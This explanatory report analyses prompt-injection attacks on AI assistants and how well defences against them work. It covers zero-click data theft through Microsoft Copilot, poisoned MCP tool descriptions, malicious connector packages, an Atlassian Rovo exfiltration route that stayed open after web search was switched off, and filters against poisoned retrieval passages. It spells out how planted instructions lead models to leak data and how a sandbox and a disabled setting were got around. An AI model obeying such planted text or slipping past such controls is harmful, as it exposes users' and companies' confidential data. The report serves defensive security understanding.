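Cato Networks, a security company, acquired Aim Security in September 2025. In 2026, the same research team, now called Cato AI Labs, found three more ways to steal data through Copilot without the user clicking anything. Simonovich (2026) announced them in *ReLeak* on December 3.

All three attacks began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary question. Microsoft's classifiers again failed to stop the email. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot refused blunt commands but followed instructions that looked like legitimate requests. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

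| Attack | Exit | What contacts the attacker's server | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Image in the answer | A Teams service | May 2025 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501) | Code interpreter | The code itself | September 17, 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132) | Generated document | Microsoft's background file processing | November 11, 2026 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115) | Image in the answer | Bing's servers | November 15, 2026 |

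The image attack worked like EchoLeak, except that Bing, rather than Teams, passed the data on when the browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an attack called SearchLeak had used a similar route through Bing before ReLeak, although it needed a click. Microsoft had fixed one relay but evidently had not blocked every other service that could pass data on in the same way.

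In the document attack, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address, and saved it to the company's storage. Microsoft's software, which processes new files in the background, then requested the link. Antipov reports that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A filter that checks only Copilot's written answers would miss the link because it is in the file.

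The third exit was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no network traffic in or out, according to Microsoft's documentation. The researchers got around the isolation, and the code sent data directly to an outside server. This flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, up from an initial 7.4. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

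Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so Microsoft took 28 to 50 days to fix the code interpreter and 83 to 109 days to fix the other two. The fixes are on Microsoft's servers, so customers don't need to install anything. Cato said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks, but such a theft would leave few traces on the victim's side. In the image attack, for example, an employee's browser would appear only to have loaded a picture from a Microsoft domain.

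Cato sells products that protect AI systems, so it benefits when people worry about these attacks. It also supplied most of the public information about ReLeak, and it claims that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. But Microsoft fixed all three flaws and rated the code interpreter flaw critical, which is good evidence that they were real. There is much less evidence on how reliably the attacks worked, because the accounts of ReLeak include no success rates.

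Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, observes that each ability Copilot gained, such as displaying images, writing files or running code, became a new way for data to leave. None of these abilities was designed for sending messages, but data could leave through them because some computer requested an address that the model had written. That computer could be the user's browser, a preview service or a file indexer, and someone adding a feature to the assistant may not consider any of these part of the assistant.

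The insurer's assistant, for example, can send data outside the company by opening a ticket, even though the claims system is internal, if that system emails customers whenever a ticket changes or fetches previews of links in tickets. The insurer would have to trace what other software does with everything the assistant writes.

Other researchers have found similar flaws in Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that the SearchLeak vulnerability could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. The victim had to click a link, but it was on a Microsoft domain, so filters for suspicious addresses might miss it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported CoSnitch, an attack by the security company Varonis that combined malicious links with poisoned entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft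 has patched the flaws behind CoSnitch too.

### How often do current models follow planted instructions?

EchoLeak and ReLeak show that data theft was possible, but not how often a model would follow the malicious instructions. The best figures on this come from the system cards that AI companies publish with new models and from tests by outside firms. These tests put the attack directly in the model's input, whereas a retrieval system would first have to retrieve it.

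An attack's success can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, which lists results from the LivePI benchmark, gave the same model an attack success rate of 10.7% in May. This was the lowest of the five models listed. The rate was 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company can't assume that any one of these figures applies to its own assistant.

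The number of attempts also makes a large difference. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. TechFeed describes a different benchmark, which Gray Swan, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes developed for the newer Claude models. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and 1,130 attacks.

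| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Joint benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Joint benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If attempts were independent, the 4.7% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because the model resists almost any attack in some scenarios. Persistence still helps a great deal. Someone attacking the insurer can send a differently worded email every day, but may not learn which ones failed or why.

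Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because they come from the same test. On that test, Opus 5, released in July 2026, cut the success rate after 15 attempts by nearly two-thirds. The test replaced an older benchmark after Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score there, so the low rates aren't just the result of an easy, outdated test.

Progress in protecting browser agents looks even faster. VentureBeat reports that professional attackers achieved a 31% hijack rate against Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards engaged, in a test across 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks in 129 would still be compatible with a true rate of up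 to about 2.3%. The Decoder also says that the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software. The insurer would get the same model but not necessarily the same safeguards.

OpenAI's models have improved as well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how a poisoned document would reach it. OpenAI describes the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

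Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model either. The system card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has its own section on prompt injection in agents. Rates for a model even a year old are weak evidence of the risk from the best current models.

### Classifiers, and attackers who adapt

Companies also add safeguards around the model, such as the injection classifiers that EchoLeak and ReLeak evaded. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker who sends 20 different emails through such a filter can expect one to reach the model. The attacker can also word the emails to evade the filter, and then the advertised rate no longer applies.

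Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined this second problem in 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its rules. For most of the defences, the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero, but those tests mainly used attacks that already existed when the defence was built. The researchers designed new attacks for each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

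Classifiers may still be useful despite this result, because many attackers will reuse old wording, and a determined one may have no way to practise against the insurer's filter. But practising is getting easier. Cato's team used AI agents to find the ReLeak flaws. According to Antipov, the agents worked under human direction, writing test cases, analysing Copilot's refusals and adjusting the next attempt. An attacker with his own Copilot subscription could presumably do the same.

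Anthropic's tests with adaptive attackers suggest that safeguards help most when the attacker has few attempts. In a coding environment, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, a 70% reduction. In a graphical interface, they lowered the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a 27% reduction. This comparison is rough because the models and settings differ.

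The model's makers reply that training and classifiers work much better together than alone. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". In a longer version, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he says that the success rate of injections falls to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes that look for injections and with Auto Mode, a feature of its coding tool. The measured rates support much of this. They also weaken any argument that training can't help because the model reads everything as one stream of text, since it evidently can learn to resist most planted commands.

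The makers have been more cautious about whether the problem can be solved completely. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk. Microsoft marks untrusted text and runs classifiers. It has also developed FIDES, which controls where information may flow, so that protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

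A low success rate also protects a single company better than it protects companies as a group. Suppose an attacker sends one email to each of 500 companies, and every assistant retrieves it, has a way to send data out, and follows the email's instructions with a probability of 0.2%, Opus 5's rate for one attempt. Each company has a 99.8% chance of escaping, but the attacker would steal from one of them on average. Real retrieval rates would be lower and some assistants would have no way to send data out, but the attacker could send another 5,000 emails at almost no cost.

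## What do tool connectors add to the risk?

EchoLeak and ReLeak misused features that Microsoft built into Copilot. A company that adds connectors to its own assistant brings in other people's code and text that its developers wrote for the model to read. Each connector may also give the assistant another source of hostile text, another store of private data or another way to act.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

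### From question to tool call

MCP has three parts. The host is the application the user sees, here the insurer's assistant. A server offers tools for tasks such as searching claims or sending email. A client inside the host connects it to a server. Some servers are programs on the user's computer, and others are internet services that another company runs.

Suppose the handler asks the assistant to email a customer about the status of a claim.

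| Step | What happens | What comes in from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The host starts a local server or contacts a remote one | With a local server, code that runs on the company's machine |
| Registration | The server sends each tool's name, description and input format, and the host puts them in the context | Text by the server's maker |
| Choice | The model reads the request and the descriptions, then writes a call, such as "send email" with a recipient and a message | Nothing new, but outside text already in the context can affect the choice |
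| Execution | The server carries out the call, using credentials for the mailbox or the claims system | The server's code again; a remote server's operator also receives the data in the call |
| Result | The host puts the server's reply in the context | Whatever the reply contains, such as a stranger's email |

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 1,856 tool descriptions from 100 server projects, an average of about 18.6 per project. At that rate, an assistant connected to four servers has about 74 descriptions in its context before the user asks anything.

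Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, a benchmark of attacks on MCP, write the model's context at step t as

c_t = (h, p, S_t, R_≤t)

Here h is the operator's fixed instructions, p is the user's task, S_t is the set of tool descriptions and R_≤t is every tool result so far. Outsiders can write to S and R, and to p if the user uploads a file. The operator fully controls only h. A planted email arrives through R, as it would without MCP, but MCP adds S as a new route for attackers. Some attacks also change the software or the network connection without putting anything in c_t, so the model never receives them and can't be trained to resist them.

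### Instructions in tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, an attacker hides an instruction in a tool's description. Suppose the insurer adds a postcode lookup tool whose description includes a rule that all outgoing email must go through a certain address for security logging. When the handler asks the assistant to email a customer, that rule is in the model's context, and the model may put the attacker's address in the recipient field. The insurer's genuine email tool then sends the message. Because the handler never looked up a postcode, the malicious tool never ran, and a record of tool calls would show only the email tool.

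Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested this with 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers. They wrote 1,348 test cases with the help of language models. In each case they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tool it chose to call. An attack counted as a success only if the model chose a genuine tool for the attacker's purpose. The average success rate over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The rate depended on the kind of instruction:

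| What the user asks for | What the hidden instruction makes the model do | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tool's own function, such as telling the time | Call a different tool, such as one that reads a secret key | 36.7% |
| A related task, such as creating a file | Call a different tool first | 26.7% |
| A task for a genuine tool, such as sending email | Call that tool with one detail changed | 46.7% |

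Changing one detail probably works best because the model is still making the call that the user wanted.

An ordinary injected command rarely works in a tool description. When Wang and colleagues moved commands from an older benchmark of poisoned tool results into tool descriptions, the commands succeeded 0.1% of the time against a small Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on. Descriptions written specifically for this kind of attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. The researchers suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many and has to state when its rule applies. They also found that the attack works better when the description gives a plausible reason for the rule.

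The models hardly ever detected the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instruction.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable. They have good evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable, since it raised the attack success rate against all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. Their evidence on model size is weaker, because with reasoning turned off, the rates showed no clear trend from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest (14.0%, 5.1%, 23.7% and 17.2%).

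A user may not notice such an attack, because the agent can still do what the user asked. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports tests of 32 poisoning cases, run five times each on eight models, in a sandbox where the agent could carry out its plans. Attacks that aimed to run a command succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 96% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 15% against Qwen3 32B. In the same tests, every model completed at least 97% of what the user had asked for.

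Newer models resist persuasive tool descriptions somewhat better. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a related system in which web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. It compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For three attacks that relied on a description's wording, average success was lower in the newer models, falling from 74% to 59%, from 52% to 39% and from 35% to 17%. Two attacks on the way pages register tools still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Stopping those attacks requires a software fix, because a better model makes little difference.

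COPEX, from October 2026, covers more kinds of attack. Birhan and colleagues ran 125 scenarios three times on each of nine models, with the same surrounding software. On average, 64.4% of attacks succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 44.3%, and Grok 4.3 the highest, at 81.6%. Attacks succeeded less often against two very small open models (61.1% and 64.5%) than against GPT-5.5 (67.5%), so capability alone doesn't predict resistance here either. One attack redirected the client's network connection and succeeded against every model, because nothing about it appeared in the models' context.

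The researchers designed all these attacks and placed them where the model would receive them, so the rates don't show how often real users suffer one. They do show that an operator shouldn't count on the model to reject a malicious connector. (The makers of the best models in COPEX have since released stronger ones.)

A description can also change after someone has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), MCP doesn't tie an approval to a particular version of a description. The insurer could review the postcode tool in January, and the tool's maker could add the rule about email in March. If the tool runs on a remote server, the maker can do this without anyone at the insurer installing an update.

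A tool server's address may also pass to someone else after an agent has been set up to call it. In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX reports on 15,465 server listings from five public registries, with 5,095 distinct hostnames among them. About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer led anywhere, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to call those servers, and could answer with different tool descriptions. OX reports no case of anyone doing this.

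Scanning tool descriptions only when a server first connects wouldn't catch later changes. Birhan and colleagues tested a scanner that checked the user's task, each description at registration and each tool result. It reduced the average success rate of eight attacks by 48.8%, but it didn't recheck descriptions after registration.

### Malicious and compromised packages

A local server is a program, and a malicious one can do damage without involving the model. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) describes a case that the security company Apiiro published in late November. Two servers on GitHub offered to let AI tools such as Claude and Cursor check a user's reward points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. The user copied the code and added it to the agent's settings, as the page instructed. When the agent started the server, the code launched a second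 process in the background. In Apiiro's test on Windows, that process fetched an encrypted file about 18 seconds later.

The file installed one program that steals data and another that hijacks the clipboard, a common way to replace a copied wallet address with the thief's. The thief's 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, though some of that may have come from victims infected another way, because the same operation had 36 live repositories.

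The malware ran before the agent's first tool call, as The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) also reports. The attack used no prompt injection. Many assistants ask the user to approve each tool call, but neither that step nor the best model available would have prevented the theft.

A legitimate server can become dangerous through the packages it relies on. Careful operators "pin" a server, fixing its version to prevent unnoticed updates. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that when the security company Corelight tested pinned servers, they still silently pulled in new dependencies. An attacker who takes over one of those dependencies could reach the insurer even though the server's own version never changed.

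Ordinary software bugs in connectors add to the risk too. *MCPThreatHive* cites a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used package for reaching remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the computer that connected to it (CVE-2025-6514). In October 2026, *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (Divya, 2026) reported 253 verified vulnerabilities across 118 servers. Some flaws will stay unpatched because the servers have been abandoned. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes coding agents that install such servers because the names appear in their training data, so a company may have one without having chosen it.

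### Credentials broader than the task

The insurer's claims connector needs to read only one file to answer a question about one claim. But it may well log in with an account that can read and change every file, because one broad account is easier to set up than many narrow ones. An attacker who controls the model through a planted instruction can then do anything the account allows.

A May 2025 demonstration with GitHub's own MCP server worked this way. Projects on GitHub can be public or private, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. As Willison describes it, the server could read those issues, access the user's private projects and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. This single connector therefore supplied all three of his conditions. An attacker could file an issue containing instructions, and a user's agent that read it might copy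 private material into a pull request the attacker could see. The theft was possible because the server had access to both public and private projects, although an agent sorting bug reports on a public project doesn't need to read private ones.

Local servers often have even broader access. Padilla notes in *Exposed by Design* (2026) that they run under the user's identity and inherit access to the user's files and settings. Such a server can therefore read a saved password even if it is advertised only as a postcode lookup tool.

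Remote servers can let in people they shouldn't. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*) and Padilla each scanned the public internet for servers and checked how they authenticate callers. Many use OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant one service access to an account on another without sharing the password.

| Survey | Sample | Result |
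|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (May 2026) | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla (July 2026) | 414 servers tested, of 640 confirmed | 91.8% had no OAuth |

Padilla's 91.8% may include servers that required a key, so it may overstate the share that were open to anyone. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, the sum of their first two groups. The rest of the gap may come from the samples, because servers without a login are easier to find and test.

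Padilla's more worrying finding about excessive rights is that the confirmed servers had 687 tools that can run any command on the server's machine, with no access controls. About three days after one scan, 41.6% of the servers he confirmed in it were gone, which suggests that many were experiments.

Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the servers without authentication, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and physical addresses. So 40.55% overstates the share of servers where missing authentication matters, though an insurer could easily make the same mistake as that company.

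Servers that use OAuth can also be insecure. The same team tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, for a total of 325 flaws. Many of these could let an attacker take over a user's account.

### Rovo: a way out that the setting missed

GitHub's server alone provided every capability needed for a theft. More often, one connector reads hostile text, a second has access to private data and a third can send data out. The danger comes from the combination, even if each connector is well made. Willison points out that the connectors' makers can't protect a user who combines tools this way, because none of them knows what else the user has connected.

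Atlassian's assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, the company's ticket system, and Confluence, its wiki. Rovo can also connect to outside services such as Slack and Microsoft 365, and Atlassian's connector catalogue covers more than 50 platforms, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Rovo in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* (August 5, 2026). A user uploads a guide to managing tickets, unaware that it contains a hidden instruction, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should. It then adds what it found to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address. The attacker reads the tickets and wiki pages in the site's logs. Rovo doesn't ask for approval before it opens the address,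 and a user who comes back to the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

PromptArmor found that turning off Rovo's web search for the whole organisation did not stop the attack. The theft needed only some way of reaching the web, and the setting left Rovo the tool that opens search results. That tool would open any address, including one that the model had just written.

PromptArmor calls this a zero-click attack. The Hacker News (2026) is more careful, since the user still has to give Rovo the poisoned file and ask for something. The attack can also work without an upload, because PromptArmor lists customer support tickets and connected apps as other places where the instruction can be hidden, and outsiders can write to many of those.

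PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, got a case number, and published after two follow-ups brought no further reply. As of August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and it noted that only PromptArmor had reported the way around the setting. Atlassian's help page, *Manage web access for Rovo*, lists two switches, one for searching the web and one for opening public web pages. Turning off the second should block PromptArmor's route, though the page doesn't mention the flaw. The page also warns that "a connected tool may not be blocked" even with that switch off.

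A second company, Varonis, found another attack on Rovo at about the same time, which it named RovoBlast. The instruction was in a link, and one click loaded it into the victim's session. Rovo's research agent, which can browse websites by itself, could then send data out. Atlassian fixed this flaw on July 8. The two companies that found the attacks both sell security services, and neither reported any real victims. Their teams worked separately, and both got data out of Rovo through its ordinary ability to request a web address.

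### Counting the paths

Suppose outsiders can write to n of an assistant's sources, and m of its tools can send or change data. An instruction from any of those sources might make the model use any of those tools, so there are

n × m

paths for an attack. Outsiders can write to three of the insurer's sources: the mailbox, the web and the claim files, which contain customers' own descriptions. Two of the assistant's tools can send or change data, by sending email and by opening tickets. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 paths.

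The insurer then connects three more sources (a chat service for repair firms, a folder for customers' uploads and a feed of online reviews) and two more tools, for making payments and sending calendar invitations. This doubles both the number of sources and the number of tools, so the number of paths quadruples to 6 × 4 = 24. A manager who approved the five additions one at a time probably did not consider the 18 new paths they created.

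A connector that both reads outside text and sends data counts on both sides. Adding one changes the total to

(n + 1)(m + 1) = nm + n + m + 1

With n = 3 and m = 2, one such connector raises the number of paths from 6 to 12.

Risk rises with the number of paths, but not in exact proportion. If each path independently had a 1% chance of leading to a successful attack in a year, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9% with six paths and 1 − 0.99²⁴ = 21.4% with 24. Real paths aren't independent, because they share a model and many of the same tools. They also differ in how much harm they can do, and a path from a stranger's email to the payment tool deserves more attention than one from a review to the calendar.

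The count can also be too low. *MCPThreatHive* describes chains in which one legitimate tool fetches hostile text and another saves it to a file. If the insurer's assistant copies a paragraph from the web into the policy wiki, the wiki becomes another source containing an outsider's text. The first six paths then become eight, even though nobody has added a connector.

### What the protocol's maintainers have changed

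The first version of MCP did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on a single computer. In March 2025 the maintainers made OAuth the framework for authentication over the web. In June they required servers to check that each access token they receive was meant for them, so that a token for one server doesn't work at another.

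The November 2025 version dealt with two of the weaknesses above. According to Auth0 (2026), which sells login software, a client should now get the user's explicit consent before it installs or runs a local server, and a server can ask for permissions as it needs them instead of all at the start. Asking for permissions as needed should lead to narrower credentials if developers use it. Asking for consent would have done little for the people who installed the fake cryptocurrency servers, because they wanted to run them.

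The July 2026 version tightened logins again. A client may no longer reuse credentials from one login service with another, and it must check which service a login response came from if the response names one. The specification's list of changes, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that responses name the service but doesn't require it. The maintainers are also phasing out dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up with a server automatically, though it still works for now. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in this feature on 96.6% of the OAuth servers they tested, which is a good reason to remove it. Another change makes it easier for a tool to stop partway through a call and ask the user to confirm, for example before it deletes data.

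Most of these changes concern who may connect to a server and with what permissions. They do much less to control the text that a properly connected server passes to the model. The July announcement includes no way for a client to verify that a tool's description is still the one the user approved. If a fraudster's email is in the insurer's mailbox, a connector with a secure login will still pass it to the model like any other message.

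## Can poisoned passages be filtered out or outvoted?

An assistant usually reads only five or ten passages per question, so software can check them before the model receives them, even though nobody can check everything that outsiders write. A filter removes passages that look planted. A voting system has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one false passage gets only one vote. Filters have removed nearly all the poisoned passages in some published tests, but often because of a pattern in how researchers write them. Voting has a mathematical guarantee, but it no longer holds when planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that answer the question.

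### What filters measure

The simplest signal is improbable wording. A small language model such as GPT-2 estimates how likely each word is, given the words before it, and the filter averages the results:

f(R) = −(1/|R|) · Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here R is the passage, |R| is its number of words, and p is the probability that the model gave word rᵢ. Researchers call this score perplexity, although it is strictly the logarithm of perplexity. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the score is 3.0. If it gives every word 1 in 5,000, as it might for a string of nonsense, the score is 8.5. The filter removes any passage that scores above a threshold, such as the score that 99% of clean passages stay below.

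Perplexity filters can catch the nonsense strings that some attacks use to get a passage retrieved, but they don't catch fluent false passages. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested such a filter on the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, and it missed all of them.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, propose RAGuard, which compares the two halves of each passage. (A benchmark and another defence have the same name.) RAGuard first retrieves more passages than the model will read, to bring in more genuine ones. It then removes a passage if any of these is true:

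- The perplexity scores of its two halves differ by an unusual amount, in either direction.
- The higher of the two scores is unusually high.
- Its embedding is unusually close to the question's.

"Unusual" means among the most extreme 2.5% of a sample of passages from the corpus. A clean passage can fail in four ways, counting the two directions in which the difference between its halves can be extreme, so RAGuard may remove up to 10% of clean passages. RAGuard should work well against PoisonedRAG, whose texts consist of a copied question followed by a statement. The two parts differ in style, and the copied question brings the text's embedding close to that of the user's question.

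Cheng and colleagues also derive a guarantee by multiplying the miss rates of the three tests. If each test missed half the poisoned passages, only 12.5% would pass all three. This calculation is valid only if the tests fail independently, but two of them use the same pair of perplexity scores, so a fluent text that passes one will probably pass the other. In the worst case, all three tests would miss the same passages, and 50% would get through.

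Other filters look for clusters of suspiciously similar passages. When an attacker plants five texts for one question, they tend to resemble each other more than genuine passages on a subject do. The first stage of TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages by the similarity of their embeddings and removes groups whose passages are too similar. RAGDefender uses cluster sizes and shared terms to estimate how many passages are planted, then removes that many of the most similar ones.

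Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, examine the model instead of the passages. As a model processes its input, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the input, once the model had processed the question and all the passages. They did this for correct answers from clean passages and for the attacker's answers from poisoned ones. They then trained a small network on groups of three examples, where a and p are of the same type and n is of the other, to minimise

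L = max( dist(a, p) − dist(a, n) + margin, 0 )

The loss is zero when the distance from a to n exceeds the distance from a to p by at least the margin. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across the tests, RevPRAG caught 96% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.5% of correct ones. It worked about as well when one passage in five was planted as when all five were, and it took about two milliseconds per answer. But it needs access to the model's internals, so the insurer couldn't use it with a rented model, though the model's provider could. It also doesn't identify which passage caused a flagged answer.

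The false-positive rate may also be too optimistic. Tan and colleagues collected only correct answers and successful attacks, leaving out wrong answers that no attack had caused. In the original PoisonedRAG experiments, 30% of answers on Natural Questions were wrong without an attack, and it is unknown how often RevPRAG would flag such errors.

### Filters that recognise a copied question

PoisonedRAG's published code puts the target question, word for word, at the front of every planted text. Kumar and Sahaym suspected that some filters were detecting little besides this copied question. They deleted only the question from each of the original texts for Natural Questions. In their corpus of about 24,000 documents, the retriever still ranked 93% of the shortened texts in the top ten for their target question.

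They ran the filters on both versions. The last row of the table is for a rule they wrote for comparison, which mainly checks whether a passage contains the user's question.

| Filter | Poison missed, question included | Clean removed | Poison missed, question deleted | Clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
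| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Check for a copied question | 0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |

Deleting the question from the poisoned passages raised RAGuard's miss rate from 0.191 to 0.763. With the question left in, the simple check beat RAGuard on both measures, so a good score on this poison is no evidence that a filter can recognise anything other than the question.

In Zou and colleagues' tests on a large corpus, deleting the question from the planted texts roughly halved their share of the top five results. But AuthChain gets its texts retrieved without copying the question word for word, so attackers have other ways to avoid this cue.

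TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because PoisonedRAG's five texts are similar to one another even without the question. An attacker can avoid this similarity by planting only one text, as CorruptRAG and AuthChain already do.

Removing the poisoned passages doesn't always restore the correct answer either. Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's own code on just the top five passages for each of 100 questions. For 86 questions, all five passages were planted, and for 84, TrustRAG removed all five. Unless the system fetches replacements, the model then has no passages to answer from, and an attacker who wanted to block the answer would have succeeded.

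### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Researchers often summarise a filter's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned passage a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Deleting the question lowered RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which determines what the filter removes. Suppose a filter gives clean passages suspicion scores between 0.01 and 0.05 and poisoned ones between 0.10 and 0.30. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but if the operator sets the threshold at 0.5, the filter removes nothing.

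In a test on medical abstracts, the planted texts were much shorter than the genuine documents, so Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words from clean documents. TrustRAG's miss rate rose from 0% to 82.7%. The researchers had also trained their own filter to test, though not to propose as a defence. It had evidently learned to flag short documents, because padding raised its miss rate from 0% to 98.6%, even though its AUROC was still 0.953.

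A new threshold would partly fix this. If it were set so that the researchers' filter removed the most suspicious 5% of clean passages, the filter would miss 32.1% of the padded poison. An operator can set such a threshold using only clean passages. When the researchers padded the poisoned texts and also deleted the question from them, the filter's ranking was no better than chance, so no threshold could help. But only 18% of those texts were still retrieved for their target question.

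The perplexity filter and RAGuard caught every poisoned text that contained shuffled words. The filter missed 36% of the texts padded with intact sentences from clean documents, and RAGuard missed 52%.

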